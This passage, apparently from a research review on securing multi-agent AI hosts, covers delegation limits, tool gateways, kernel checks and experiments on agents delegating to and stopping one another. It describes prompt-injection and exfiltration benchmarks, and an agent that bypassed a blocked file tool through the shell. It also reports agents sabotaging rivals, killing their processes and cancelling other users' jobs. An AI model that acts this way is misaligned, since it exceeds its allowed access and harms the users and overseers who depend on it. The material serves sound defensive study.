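With 2,000 bytes of messages, the limit is 16,000 bits. That is a tiny part of a large code repository but enough for a hundred 20-character passwords, so the method protects bulk data much better than it protects short secrets. The limit also fails if the private agent can signal in another way, such as through the timing or number of its messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a message budget.

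At call time, the host can use shared state. It can record that the reader has opened an invoice, label the reader's messages as private, and refuse the researcher's web requests once the researcher has received one of those messages. Zhou and Zhang point out that such methods work only if the labels stay accurate at every boundary. If the parent summarises the reader's findings in its own words, the host has to label the summary too.

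Tests suggest that detecting unsafe flows across several agents is harder than watching one agent. *SafeFlow* (2026) presents a system that tracks risk labels across tasks, messages and tool calls, and compares it with four others on a benchmark of attacks. Attacks on SafeFlow succeeded 10.0% of the time when the unsafe flow was visible from one agent's position, and 13.6% when it appeared only across several agents. The other four systems also did worse on the second kind, and attacks on them succeeded much more often, from 40.6% to 74.0% of the time. SafeFlow can miss an attack if its records lack the link between two events.

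A child's run also has to affect what its parent may do next. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the host at least add the highest sensitivity level the child encountered, and any information barriers involved, to the parent's record. They regard the rest of the problem as unsolved.

### The gap between check and use

An approval at construction covers the agent as it was at that moment, and may no longer hold if the agent changes. Security researchers call the general problem "time of check to time of use", where a program checks something, such as a file, and someone changes it before the program uses it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents a benchmark of 66 tasks for studying this problem in AI agents. Three countermeasures together reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in the agents' runs only from 12% to 8%.

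The agent itself may change. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses the term "agentic authority drift" for changes in what an agent can do while its model and code appear the same. For example, someone might widen the reader agent's credentials, drop an approval requirement or give it a tool that can write files.

A host can handle changes made after an agent is built by freezing the agent's authority or by checking the agent again. Grida's *Execution authority*, a specification for hosts, uses the first approach. The host fixes an agent's authority before the agent starts, so later changes to the parent's settings don't affect a child that is already running. The host still has to check each web connection, including any redirect to another site, against that fixed authority.

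*KYA* (2026) describes a system that rechecks an agent's configuration by calculating a hash from 18 of its fields, including the prompt, tools, model and access level. When the hash changes, the system shows an operator what is different. A matching hash doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because the system doesn't detect changes that a provider makes to a model under the same name, or changes to the tools and documents that the agent relies on.

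With freezing, a developer who removes a dangerous tool from a definition also has to stop the agents already using it. A better rule might be to freeze additions but apply removals immediately, because a removal can interrupt the child's work but can't give the child more authority.

Either method also has to cover the right files. In the earlier example, a script inspects each command so that a child can read a database but not change it. If someone edits the script to approve every command, the child's definition file and its hash stay the same.

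*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) measured how often this kind of change happens in software deployment. In the history of 20 public projects, 542 commits (saved sets of changes) altered a file that an approved deployment or similar run would read. In 296 of these commits (55%), the approved file stayed the same. These were ordinary edits, not attacks. One project accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 44%.

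A host could instead tie the approval to a snapshot of the whole project, but then any unrelated edit would cancel it. Tying it to only the files that matter would have required a new approval for about one commit in ten, but those files are hard to list. When Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do it, they calculated the hash correctly in 61 of 62 runs but often included different files. In 16 runs on one deployment, they chose five different sets, and two runs left out all 42 files that described what the deployment would create. The host should therefore check the agent's list against a more dependable one, such as the record that a deployment tool keeps of the files it loads.

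### A gateway before every tool

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines narrowing at each delegation with a check on every tool call. At the start of a session, the host creates a signed record called an envelope. It contains the permitted resources (R), types of action (A) and classes of data (D), and a list of forbidden combinations of actions (X). When one agent delegates to another, the host combines the parent's scope with the scope for the child's role:

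(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The child agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but every prohibition that appears in either. It also inherits a record of the budget already used, so delegation can't reset the count.

Every tool call then goes through a gateway outside the model, which allows the call only if it meets six conditions:

1. **Identity.** The agent making the call has a verified identity in the chain of delegation.
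2. **Scope.** The action is within the agent's permissions and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. **Context.** The call belongs to this task and the current version of the policy, so nobody can reuse an authorization from another session.
4. **Approval.** If the action could have a serious effect, it needs a single-use approval for that exact action and its inputs.
5. **Evidence.** The gateway can write to its log. If it can't, it refuses the call.
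6. **Intent.** The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

In the billing repair, one forbidden combination could be reading confidential data and sending data outside the company. When the reader opens an invoice, the gateway records this in the session's history. If the researcher later tries to send data outside the company, the gateway refuses because that would complete the combination. The history covers the whole session, so the host doesn't need to follow the messages between the siblings.

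As a result, the rule can block safe actions. The gateway would refuse the researcher even if the researcher had never received anything from the reader. The rule also ignores order, so if the researcher sends out a harmless question first, the reader can no longer open an invoice. When order matters, the system also supports forbidden sequences, such as reading a document, writing it to another file and then sending that file to a colleague.

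Muruaga proves that agents can't produce a forbidden outcome this way if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the gateway handles requests one at a time. If the gateway checked two requests at the same moment, both could pass, as with budgets.

The tests checked whether the gateway could stop attacks without relying on the model to resist them. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the test software inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one. The gateway blocked every attempt to send data out, whereas between 75% and 100% succeeded without it, depending on the type of task. The gateway also blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks in another benchmark, InjecAgent, but 39.9% of them succeeded when Muruaga removed one pair from the list of forbidden combinations.

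The gateway was much weaker against attacks that need only one permitted action. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of the attacks that cause harm directly still succeeded. An attacker can also read data in one session and send it out in another, because each session has its own history. In separate AgentDojo runs, the gateway lowered the agents' completion rate for user tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. Muruaga wrote separate rules for each type of task, so an organisation with less carefully fitted rules might see worse results.

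The rules also depend on how someone classifies each tool. In one benchmark, a tool for exporting data was labeled "write" instead of "send outside", and the gateway let it through. Fetching a web page looks like reading but can also send data out. If the host classifies it as reading, it won't detect the forbidden pair.

### Rules that need both checks

Many rules are easiest to set before an agent starts and to apply while it works. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, and the host checks every tool call against it. The model finishes the policy before the agent begins work, so a sentence planted in a bug report that the agent reads later can't influence the policy.

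The tools an agent gets at construction also affect how precise later checks can be. One policy in *Tether* (2026) forbids an agent from uploading a file that it copied from a confidential one, unless it has rewritten the copy since. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the host can keep track of each copy. If it has a shell, the host receives only the text of each command and can enforce the policy only approximately. A command may also run a script whose actions never reach the host, the problem that ActPlane addresses.

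The table below sorts nine rules for the billing repair by when the host has to act.

| Rule | When | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| A child's grant is no larger than its parent's | Construction | Compares the two grants, and checks any later addition separately |
| The tree has at most three levels | Construction | Counts the levels above the new child |
| The reader's definition is the one a person approved | Both | Compares hashes at the start, then freezes the definition or checks it again after an edit |
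| The reader makes at most 30 model calls | Both | Sets the limit at construction and counts the calls during use |
| The tester may run the test folder but not delete it | Use | Inspects each command, and ideally limits what the running program can reach |
| The reader makes no web requests after opening an invoice | Use | Records what the reader has opened; withholding web access at construction also works, but prevents some permitted work |
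| The reader and the researcher don't leak an invoice together | Both | Limits their messages at construction and keeps a shared history during use |
| A person approves each refund | Use | Pauses the call until someone approves that exact refund; in a fixed workflow, a check in advance can find routes that skip approval |
| Every refund is eventually followed by a notice to the customer | Construction, if the workflow is fixed | Checks that every route from the refund leads to the notice; a gate at each call can't guarantee it |

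## Tests of whether the checks hold in running software

A host can have the right rule and still fail to apply it, because an agent may reach the same file or website by a route that the rule doesn't cover. Tests on running software can reveal this failure, which a proof about a single check can't do.

### One policy at four places

Organisations often check agents' actions in several places and expect the same policy to give the same answer everywhere. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested this expectation on Oathpost, a system that Shaw also built. Oathpost can check an action at four places:

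1. in a wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's own program
2. in a gateway in front of an MCP tool server
3. in a proxy that handles the agent's web requests
4. in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call

All four send a description of the action to the same decision service, which applies the policy, returns "allow" or "deny", and logs the result.

Shaw used differential testing, giving the same input to systems that should behave alike and comparing what they do. Any difference points to a fault, even if nobody has written down the right answer. Shaw used 180 test cases that came with Oathpost and generated 1,360 more, many with awkward inputs such as unusual spellings of a network address. Shaw then compared the results at the other three places with the wrapper's. In 1,865 comparisons per run, the decisions, the verdicts on each rule and the log entries all matched.

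The exception was a group of five generated cases, each containing a very large whole number. The hook measures the size of a request before passing it on, and its measuring code can't handle such numbers. It treated the error as an oversized request and never sent the request to the decision service, which denied all five cases when the other places sent them. If the session was set to "fail closed", the hook refused the action but left no record of a decision. If it was set to "fail open", the default, the hook gave no verdict, so the decision fell to the coding agent's own permission system. Shaw tested this part with the hook alone, so it is unclear whether a real coding agent would have carried out the action.

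The fault was in code that runs before the decision service is called, so a proof that the service applies the policy correctly would still have been valid.

Some products fail closed, meaning they block an action when the check on it fails. Li and colleagues tested this in Claude Code and Codex by replacing the replies of the models that review actions with five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection. Both products blocked the action in all five cases, though only after one to three minutes of retries.

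Shaw's result also says nothing about the cases that a place could not carry, and there were many of them:

| Place | Cases compared, of 1,540 | Cases about delegation rules, of 336 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper (the baseline) | 1,540 | 336 | 39.5 ms |
| MCP gateway | 345 | 8 | 91.8 ms |
| Web proxy | 1,173 | 8 | 54.7 ms |
| Hook | 347 | 14 | 43.9 ms |

The third column matters most for child agents. Oathpost's delegation rules limit how many times one agent can pass a task to another and require a delegated call to name the grant that authorizes it. None of the few cases that reached the other three places included a chain of delegation. Web requests have no field for a chain, and although the gateway can read one, Shaw's tests never sent it any. When Shaw deleted the code that passes delegation details on from the gateway, Oathpost's own tests still passed.

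A rule can also have no effect where the information it needs is missing. If an operator lists the permitted websites but the gateway doesn't report an action's destination, the decision service marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the action. The log records this, but an operator who reads only the policy would think the list was in force.

Shaw also broke the software on purpose to see what the tests would detect. When one of the places dropped an action's inputs before requesting a decision, comparing the decisions revealed the fault in 120 of 217 cases. In the other 97, the decision was the same without the inputs, and only comparing the requests revealed the fault. Matching decisions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The tests missed 73 of 149 small changes to the code at the three places, although some of those 73 don't affect how the software behaves.

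The numbers come from one unreleased system that its builder tested on artificial cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often other systems disagree.

### When one tool refuses and another doesn't

Li and colleagues found a simpler gap in products that people already use. They turned off approval prompts and asked agents to write a file outside the project folder. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, even when the path went through a link, but its shell tool had no such check. In five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell every time, including four times after the file tool had blocked it. The agent was not under attack and used the shell to complete its assigned task.

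Web access had the same problem. The built-in fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host they are contacting, but a shell command reached an internal address in all three products that Li and colleagues tested.

Even if someone proved that Gemini CLI's file tool can't name a path outside the agent's folders, as L3M's developers did for their own tool, the agent could still write a file outside those folders through the shell. L3M addresses this by running its ordinary shell in a separate sandbox. The theorem doesn't cover that sandbox, so confidence in it depends on argument and on the operating system.

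The policy can also miss some attacks. In *AGENTCAP*'s tests on AgentDojo, the share of successful attacks fell from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. Some of the remaining attacks only required the agent to write a certain reply, which no check on tools can prevent. Others changed an input that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or arrived through a data field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

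### Moving the check into the operating system

Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, runs its check inside the Linux kernel, below all the tools. The kernel is the part of the operating system that every program, including a script an agent has just written, must go through to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

In ActPlane's notation, a rule that lets the tester write only to its own folder could look like this:

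```
source TESTER = exec "start-tester"

rule tester-folder:
  block write file "**" if TESTER
    unless target "/billing/test-output/**"
  because "Write test results to /billing/test-output."
```

- The `source` line puts the label TESTER on any process that runs `start-tester`, the program that would launch the tester here. Programs started by that process get the label too.
- The `rule` line gives the rule a name.
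- The `block` line refuses a write to any file by a process with the label. ActPlane can also `kill` the process, or `notify` the agent and let the action go ahead.
- The `unless` line exempts the tester's own folder. A real rule would probably also have to exempt temporary files.
- The `because` line is the message the agent gets when the kernel refuses.

This works only if the tester has its own process. If a host runs the parent and its children in one process, the kernel can't distinguish one agent's writes from another's.

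Labels also pass between processes through files. If the parent reads a file that the tester wrote, the parent gets the TESTER label and the tester's restriction. ActPlane provides the `lineage-includes` condition for rules that should depend only on which process started which. With it, a rule could reserve the output folder for processes descended from `start-tester`, regardless of what files other processes have read.

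Other conditions depend on earlier events. Zheng and colleagues took one from a real project: any attempt to commit code is killed unless the tests have passed since the last change to a source file. Editing a source file after the tests pass therefore blocks commits until they pass again.

ActPlane applies a version of narrowing to rules instead of permissions. Each tree of processes can have a policy area, called a domain, and a child domain inherits all its parent's rules. An agent can add rules to its own domain while it works, but the kernel rejects any change that would weaken an inherited rule.

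#### How well it worked

Zheng and colleagues picked 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 projects and had an agent write five short work histories for each rule. In two, the agent follows the rule. In the other three, it breaks the rule directly through a tool, through a script, or through a harmless-looking file that triggers the forbidden action. The agent under test then continued each history for up to five steps. A language model judged whether the system had dealt with the violation, or had left a compliant agent alone, and people checked a sample of its judgments.

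| System | Correct outcomes, of 190 | Violations handled, of 114 | Compliant runs disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that approves each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns matched against tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without its messages | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane did about as well as the first three systems on direct violations, and its lead came mostly from the scripts and the hidden actions. The systems that watch tool calls handled almost none of the hidden actions.

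ActPlane's explanatory messages mattered about as much as its position in the kernel. ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations with the messages and 75.4% without them, but the agent complied in 97.7% of detected cases with them and only 31.4% without. A bare "permission denied" doesn't include the reason for the block, so the agent may just try something else. False alarms were more common with the messages, probably because many rules only warn the agent and so have no effect when the messages are removed.

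Most of the remaining errors came from translating a project's wording into precise rules. Some rules were too narrow and missed violations, while others were too broad and caught permitted work. After the translating agent saw the 28 missed cases and revised its rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of them. This shows that people or agents can repair the rules, but not that the repaired rules would do better on new cases.

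A second experiment used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks whose instructions call for something unsafe, such as leaking credentials. An agent wrote the rules in advance from the task descriptions alone. Without ActPlane, 106 runs ended in unsafe behaviour, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it. A check in the kernel has fewer routes around it, but ActPlane still failed to prevent 28 of the unsafe runs. Some of these failures were harmful messages or file contents, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. In others, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database through a service that the kernel rules didn't cover.

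The slowdown was small. With 32 rules loaded, a replay of typical agent work took 1.9% longer, and building the Linux kernel, which starts far more programs, took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed under about 8.4%. These figures come from runs in which no rule was broken.

None of these experiments had a child agent try to weaken a rule inherited from its parent. Agents in a separate coding test submitted 110 rule changes, but they did so to refine the rules, not to escape them.

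### What L3M's limits cost

L3M's theorems limit what an agent can do, so Eisenach and colleagues tested how much useful work it can still do. They ran L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that gives an agent a computer, an instruction and a set of tests to pass. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task and 75 minutes for each. For comparison, they ran Claude Code with all its permission checks switched off.

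A tool is called "tame" if L3M can undo what it does or if a token limits its reach in advance. The shell isn't tame, but editing a file is, because the host keeps the old version. Pushing code to a permitted server is also tame even though it can't be undone, so a tame tool isn't necessarily harmless.

| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once | Model calls per successful attempt | Tokens per successful attempt |
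|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.4 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.7 million |
| L3M with a shell and review, disputed calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.1 million |
| L3M with a shell and review, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.8 million |
| L3M, tame tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.7 million |
| L3M, tame tools only, no self-written tools | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.2 million |

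The cleanest comparison is between L3M with and without a shell, since the rest of the host stays the same. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools can do about two thirds of what the shell can, which is right for the share of tasks solved at least once. But the number of successful attempts drops from 34 to 18 without the shell, so only a little over half remain.

The gap between L3M and Claude Code is harder to interpret. Claude Code's shell could reach the internet and L3M's couldn't. Nobody had tuned L3M's prompts or tool descriptions, while Anthropic has had a long time to tune Claude Code. Eisenach and colleagues also chose tasks that an earlier Claude Code run had typically finished within an hour. L3M solved far fewer tasks than Claude Code even with a shell and no review, so the shell ban explains only part of the difference.

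**Self-written tools** made little difference. The rise from 24.3% to 27.0% is one more task out of 37, which could easily be chance. Agents used such tools in 5 of the 18 successful attempts. The prompts did little to encourage their use, so the result may understate what the tools could do.

In **review**, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than the agent's, judges whether a shell command is safe before it runs and may suggest a safer alternative. The agent can accept the alternative, withdraw the command or defend it. If the two models still disagree, the question goes to a person, but in these runs the person's answer was fixed in advance.

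About 90% of shell commands were ultimately judged safe. The agent switched to a safer tool for about 6% and withdrew the command in 2% of cases. Only 2.4% ended in a dispute that a person would have had to settle. Review did not noticeably change how many tasks the agents solved, but each reviewed command took about 2.6 extra model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds.

The benchmark measures the overhead of the limits. It contained no attackers, so it can't show whether review would stop a harmful command or whether the 90% were actually safe. The evidence that the limits work still depends on the theorems and on the parts of L3M that people have to trust.

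### Attempts to create a child with too much authority

A simple, direct test of a construction-time check would have a parent agent ask for a child with access to a folder, website or tool that the parent doesn't have. The experimenter would record whether the host refuses and what the child can actually do. No experiment from 2026 appears to have done this systematically on a widely used host, though several come close.

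In the 45 runs by Li and colleagues described earlier, no child had more authority than its parent, at least for writing outside the project folder, but no parent requested a child with more authority.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) examines the settings of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. A child agent loses the right to edit the shared task list and, under the default depth limit, to start further children, but it keeps much of its parent's power over files and the shell. One kind of agent in the audit, apparently OpenCode's "explore" child, can use the file tool to read `.env` files, which often hold passwords, without asking a person. Both kinds of top-level agent must ask first, so by a strict reading of narrowing, the child has a permission its parent lacks. This matters less in practice because all of these agents may use the shell, which can read the same files.

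The other tests were run by developers on their own research systems. In scripted scenarios, *AGENTCAP* rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds, so the delay is no reason to leave this check out. But *AGENTCAP* gives permissions to an existing agent and doesn't test whether a host builds a new agent with the right tools, folders and credentials.

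*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a host whose agents can start child processes. It reports no unauthorized effects in 119 cases and no wrongful refusals in 119 cases. These totals cover the whole host, so they don't show how it handled requests to create children with too much authority.

*DelegateGuard*, which addresses the question most directly, treats the creation of a new delegate as an action that needs permission. It finds that narrowing prevents a delegate from gaining authority. It also proves that narrowing cannot prevent a leak when an agent may send data to a destination that an outsider can watch, because no check that ignores the content and amount of the data can do so.

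For Claude Code, OpenClaw, Hermes and most other products with construction-time checks, the evidence is therefore mainly their documentation. L3M has proofs about its check at creation, but its benchmark didn't test that check. Shaw's method would suit an experiment on these checks. A tester could try to give a child one forbidden permission by every route a host offers: making the first request, resuming a finished child, editing the child's definition file, messaging an agent that already has the permission, and starting a second copy of the program from a shell. The results could differ between routes, as they do with Claude Code's limit on running children.

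## Experiments on how agents delegate, lead and stop one another

Even if all the host's checks work, the parent in the billing repair can still tell the reader agent to investigate the wrong fault, ignore a correct answer or stop the tester halfway through a useful run. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well models delegate to, lead and stop other agents. In most of them the agents were peers with no parent, so the results apply only partly to agent trees.

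### Briefing a child and using its answer

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, compared one agent that searched the web with a parent agent that had no search tool and had to get its facts from children. Each question asked for several separate facts, such as the release years of five books. Each child ran on the same model as its parent, started with an empty context and returned only its final answer. Some facts were old enough for the models to remember from training, and others were too new. The table shows average accuracy over four models and four sets of questions.

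| Arrangement | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent without search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Parent that must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Parent that may delegate or answer from memory | 74% | 64% |

Delegation did not improve accuracy on the older facts, and it lowered accuracy on the newer ones by about ten percentage points. This happened even though the questions should suit delegation, because no fact depends on another and each child agent can work with a short context. GPT-5 did worst on recent economic growth figures, where its accuracy fell from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate.

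Parents often added guessed details to their requests. One parent, looking for the release year of the book *The Calamity Club*, sent its child a request about a film of that name. Nous Research warns developers about requests with too little context, but guessed context can mislead a child just as badly. In another run, a website blocked the child from opening a page. The child didn't report this, so the parent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. One parent rejected the correct year for a novel because it recalled a different one.

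Instructing child agents to report failed searches helped only a little. The models all date from 2025, so current ones may write better requests, but they would still have to judge a child's answer without seeing the pages it came from.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of whether an agent notices that a source is unreliable. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The listener could catch the lies by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports, but nobody had warned it that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

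A parent agent can catch errors by comparing its children's reports only if the children's tasks overlap, which means having two children look at the same code. A second child on the same model may also repeat the first one's mistake. In one of Anthropic's trials, 18 of 30 agents on the same model gave their code branch the same name.

### Passing on a restriction

A parent also has to tell its children what the user has forbidden. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether restrictions are lost when one agent hands work to another. In each run, a reviewer with the full record identified a condition that had to be met before the work could go ahead, such as a security approval. A second step turned the review into a handoff note. A third agent, which had the note but not the full policy, then chose an action.

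In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality to complete later. The third agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

When the researchers passed the restriction on unchanged, it always survived, and no agent chose a forbidden action. When the note left the problem to whoever was responsible for it, the restriction lost its force in 76.7% of runs, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened 97.2% of the restrictions but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9% of runs. Checking only the final action would therefore have missed most of the weakened restrictions.

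Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoff notes, most of them damaged, and added four facts to each: that the action was blocked, what had to happen first, who could approve it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the label that the action was blocked was enough, but adding only the missing requirement left the rate at 73.4%. A parent agent should therefore write "do not send this" instead of "approval is pending".

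Instructing the third agent to check its authorization, with the notes unchanged, also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%. With a simulated permission lookup, there were none. A gate in the host can do that lookup whatever the note contains. If the user in the billing repair wants no message to reach customers before a manager approves it, the safest way to pass on this restriction is to give the writer no permission to send mail.

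The researchers chose the conditions that weakened the notes, and their standard instructions let the third agent proceed if a note contained only a caveat. The percentages show how much harm a softened note can do, but a parent outside those conditions might soften restrictions much less often.

Groups of agents may also behave worse for other reasons. Anthropic found that in simulated consulting and software firms, teams of agents with different roles reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

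### Dividing up a large job

Anthropic tested a large search by giving 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the group used about a third as many tokens per flaw. However, roughly half of the group's flaws were outside the core folders where the independent agents had to look, and within those folders both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find, although its agents also built their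 own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The model also mattered a great deal, since a group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

The group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. A parent agent that needs every folder checked should assign the folders, even if child agents would find more flaws in total by choosing their own.

Building software is harder to divide among agents than searching for flaws. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's search, but each agent's code has to work with everyone else's. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams to form, and a third made one agent the "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games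 were bad. Only the prompt changed between versions, so the CEO's authority depended on the other agents' willingness to follow it.

Results differed much more between models than between prompts. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. They merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged a high proportion of their pull requests.

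Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a similar problem in pairs of agents. On Stanford's CooperBench benchmark, the best coding agents of the time lost nearly half their capability when they worked together.

### Putting one agent in charge

A leader made much more difference in an experiment where agents had to share something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared one agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives results for Opus 5, then Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the share of the best possible result that the agents achieved, and the clinic row shows how often they booked an urgent patient in time and also found a new appointment for the patient they displaced.

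| Environment | What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Tokens for overnight jobs | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merge queue | Test machines needed before a release | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

In a fourth environment, where personal assistants arranged group food orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the team did.

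With the computing budget, the share of agents that ever acted fell as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Jobs started automatically, so without intervention the budget went to unimportant work as well as important work.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it could only advise. Claude teams with either kind of lead did better than teams without one at every size. When the lead also had an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight even did better than the single agent. That comparison is not quite fair, because every lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the single agent's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone".

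The merge queue shows how much those instructions matter. In the hardest version, four changes to a program competed for one test machine, and there was time for only three. The single agent achieved 79% of the best possible result. The teams did as follows:

| Team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No lead | 65% | 55% |
| A lead with no written guidance | 38% | 44% |
| No lead, but a written charter for setting priorities | 81% | 58% |
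| No lead, but the release manager's order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| No lead, but the order and an instruction to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |
| A lead, the order and a decision to drop the last change | 95% | 96% |

Adding a lead without guidance made both teams worse. A team with the release manager's order could do very well without a lead. The last three rows come from only four or five runs each, so chance could explain a difference as large as that between 97% and 83% for Opus 5.

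Clear priorities helped in the clinic too. Agents often had the facts they needed but offered urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list, because a same-day visit meant moving someone else's routine appointment. The strongest set of instructions told them to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's rate.

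A parent becomes the leader of its children by creating them, but this doesn't tell it what the user's priorities are. If the developer in the billing repair cares more about correcting future invoices than explaining old ones, the parent needs this information before it divides its 100 model calls. The comparison isn't exact, because each agent in these teams had its own user, whereas a parent's children normally all work for the same person.

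### Making an agent read its messages first

In the group orders and bookings, an agent often placed the order before reading a message that should have changed it, such as one user's request for only a side dish. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had gone to the agent responsible, but it was in that agent's context at the time in only 47–67%. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when they had it in context and 19–36% of the time when they did not.

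Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs by Claude teams with different fixes. With no changes, 45.5% of the Opus 5 runs and 30.3% of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeded the second time. Allowing only a lead to place the order did about as well as changing nothing. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read all its waiting messages, the success rates rose to 73.1% and 62.3%. In a separate test, written rules against ordering too early helped somewhat, but the teams still did much worse than the single agent.

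A host could apply the same block to a parent's corrections. In Hermes, a steering message can arrive after the child has written its answer. If the host refused any action that can't be undone while a message from the parent was waiting, the child couldn't push a wrong fix before reading the correction. The block would ensure only that the message reaches the model, and agents in these experiments often failed to honour the request even when it was in context.

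More communication doesn't always help. In directly comparable runs, Opus 5's clinic teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases when the agents couldn't message one another and 69.5% when they could. The agents shared patient notes in both versions, which may have been all the communication they needed.

### Who may stop whom

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents with conflicting instructions can stop one another. Three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. Each had its own machine, but the program was on a fourth machine that they shared. At first, none knew about the others.

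All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled their rivals' accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the conflict never settled.

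Agents sometimes behaved badly on the way to a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others and only later restored their access. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between their versions of the program, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. This ended the fighting, but the agents had decided for themselves which user's instructions to follow.

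In *Worse Together*, agents could interfere with each other more easily through the computing budget. Any agent could cancel any user's job with a tool called `labctl_cancel`, and another tool could reduce a job's workers to zero. The GPT and Qwen models used these tools on other users' jobs, without agreement or notice, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. A Claude model decided which cases counted, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its decisions against human judgments.

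These differences are a good reason for the host to decide who may stop whom. If the host relies on the agents' restraint, replacing one model with another could turn agents that leave one another's jobs alone into ones that kill several a night. Keeping a record isn't enough, because the shared system already logged who cancelled each job, and the agents were told so in its policy file. Hermes already limits who may stop whom, but under OpenAI's documented rules the reader agent might be able to interrupt its sibling, the tester.

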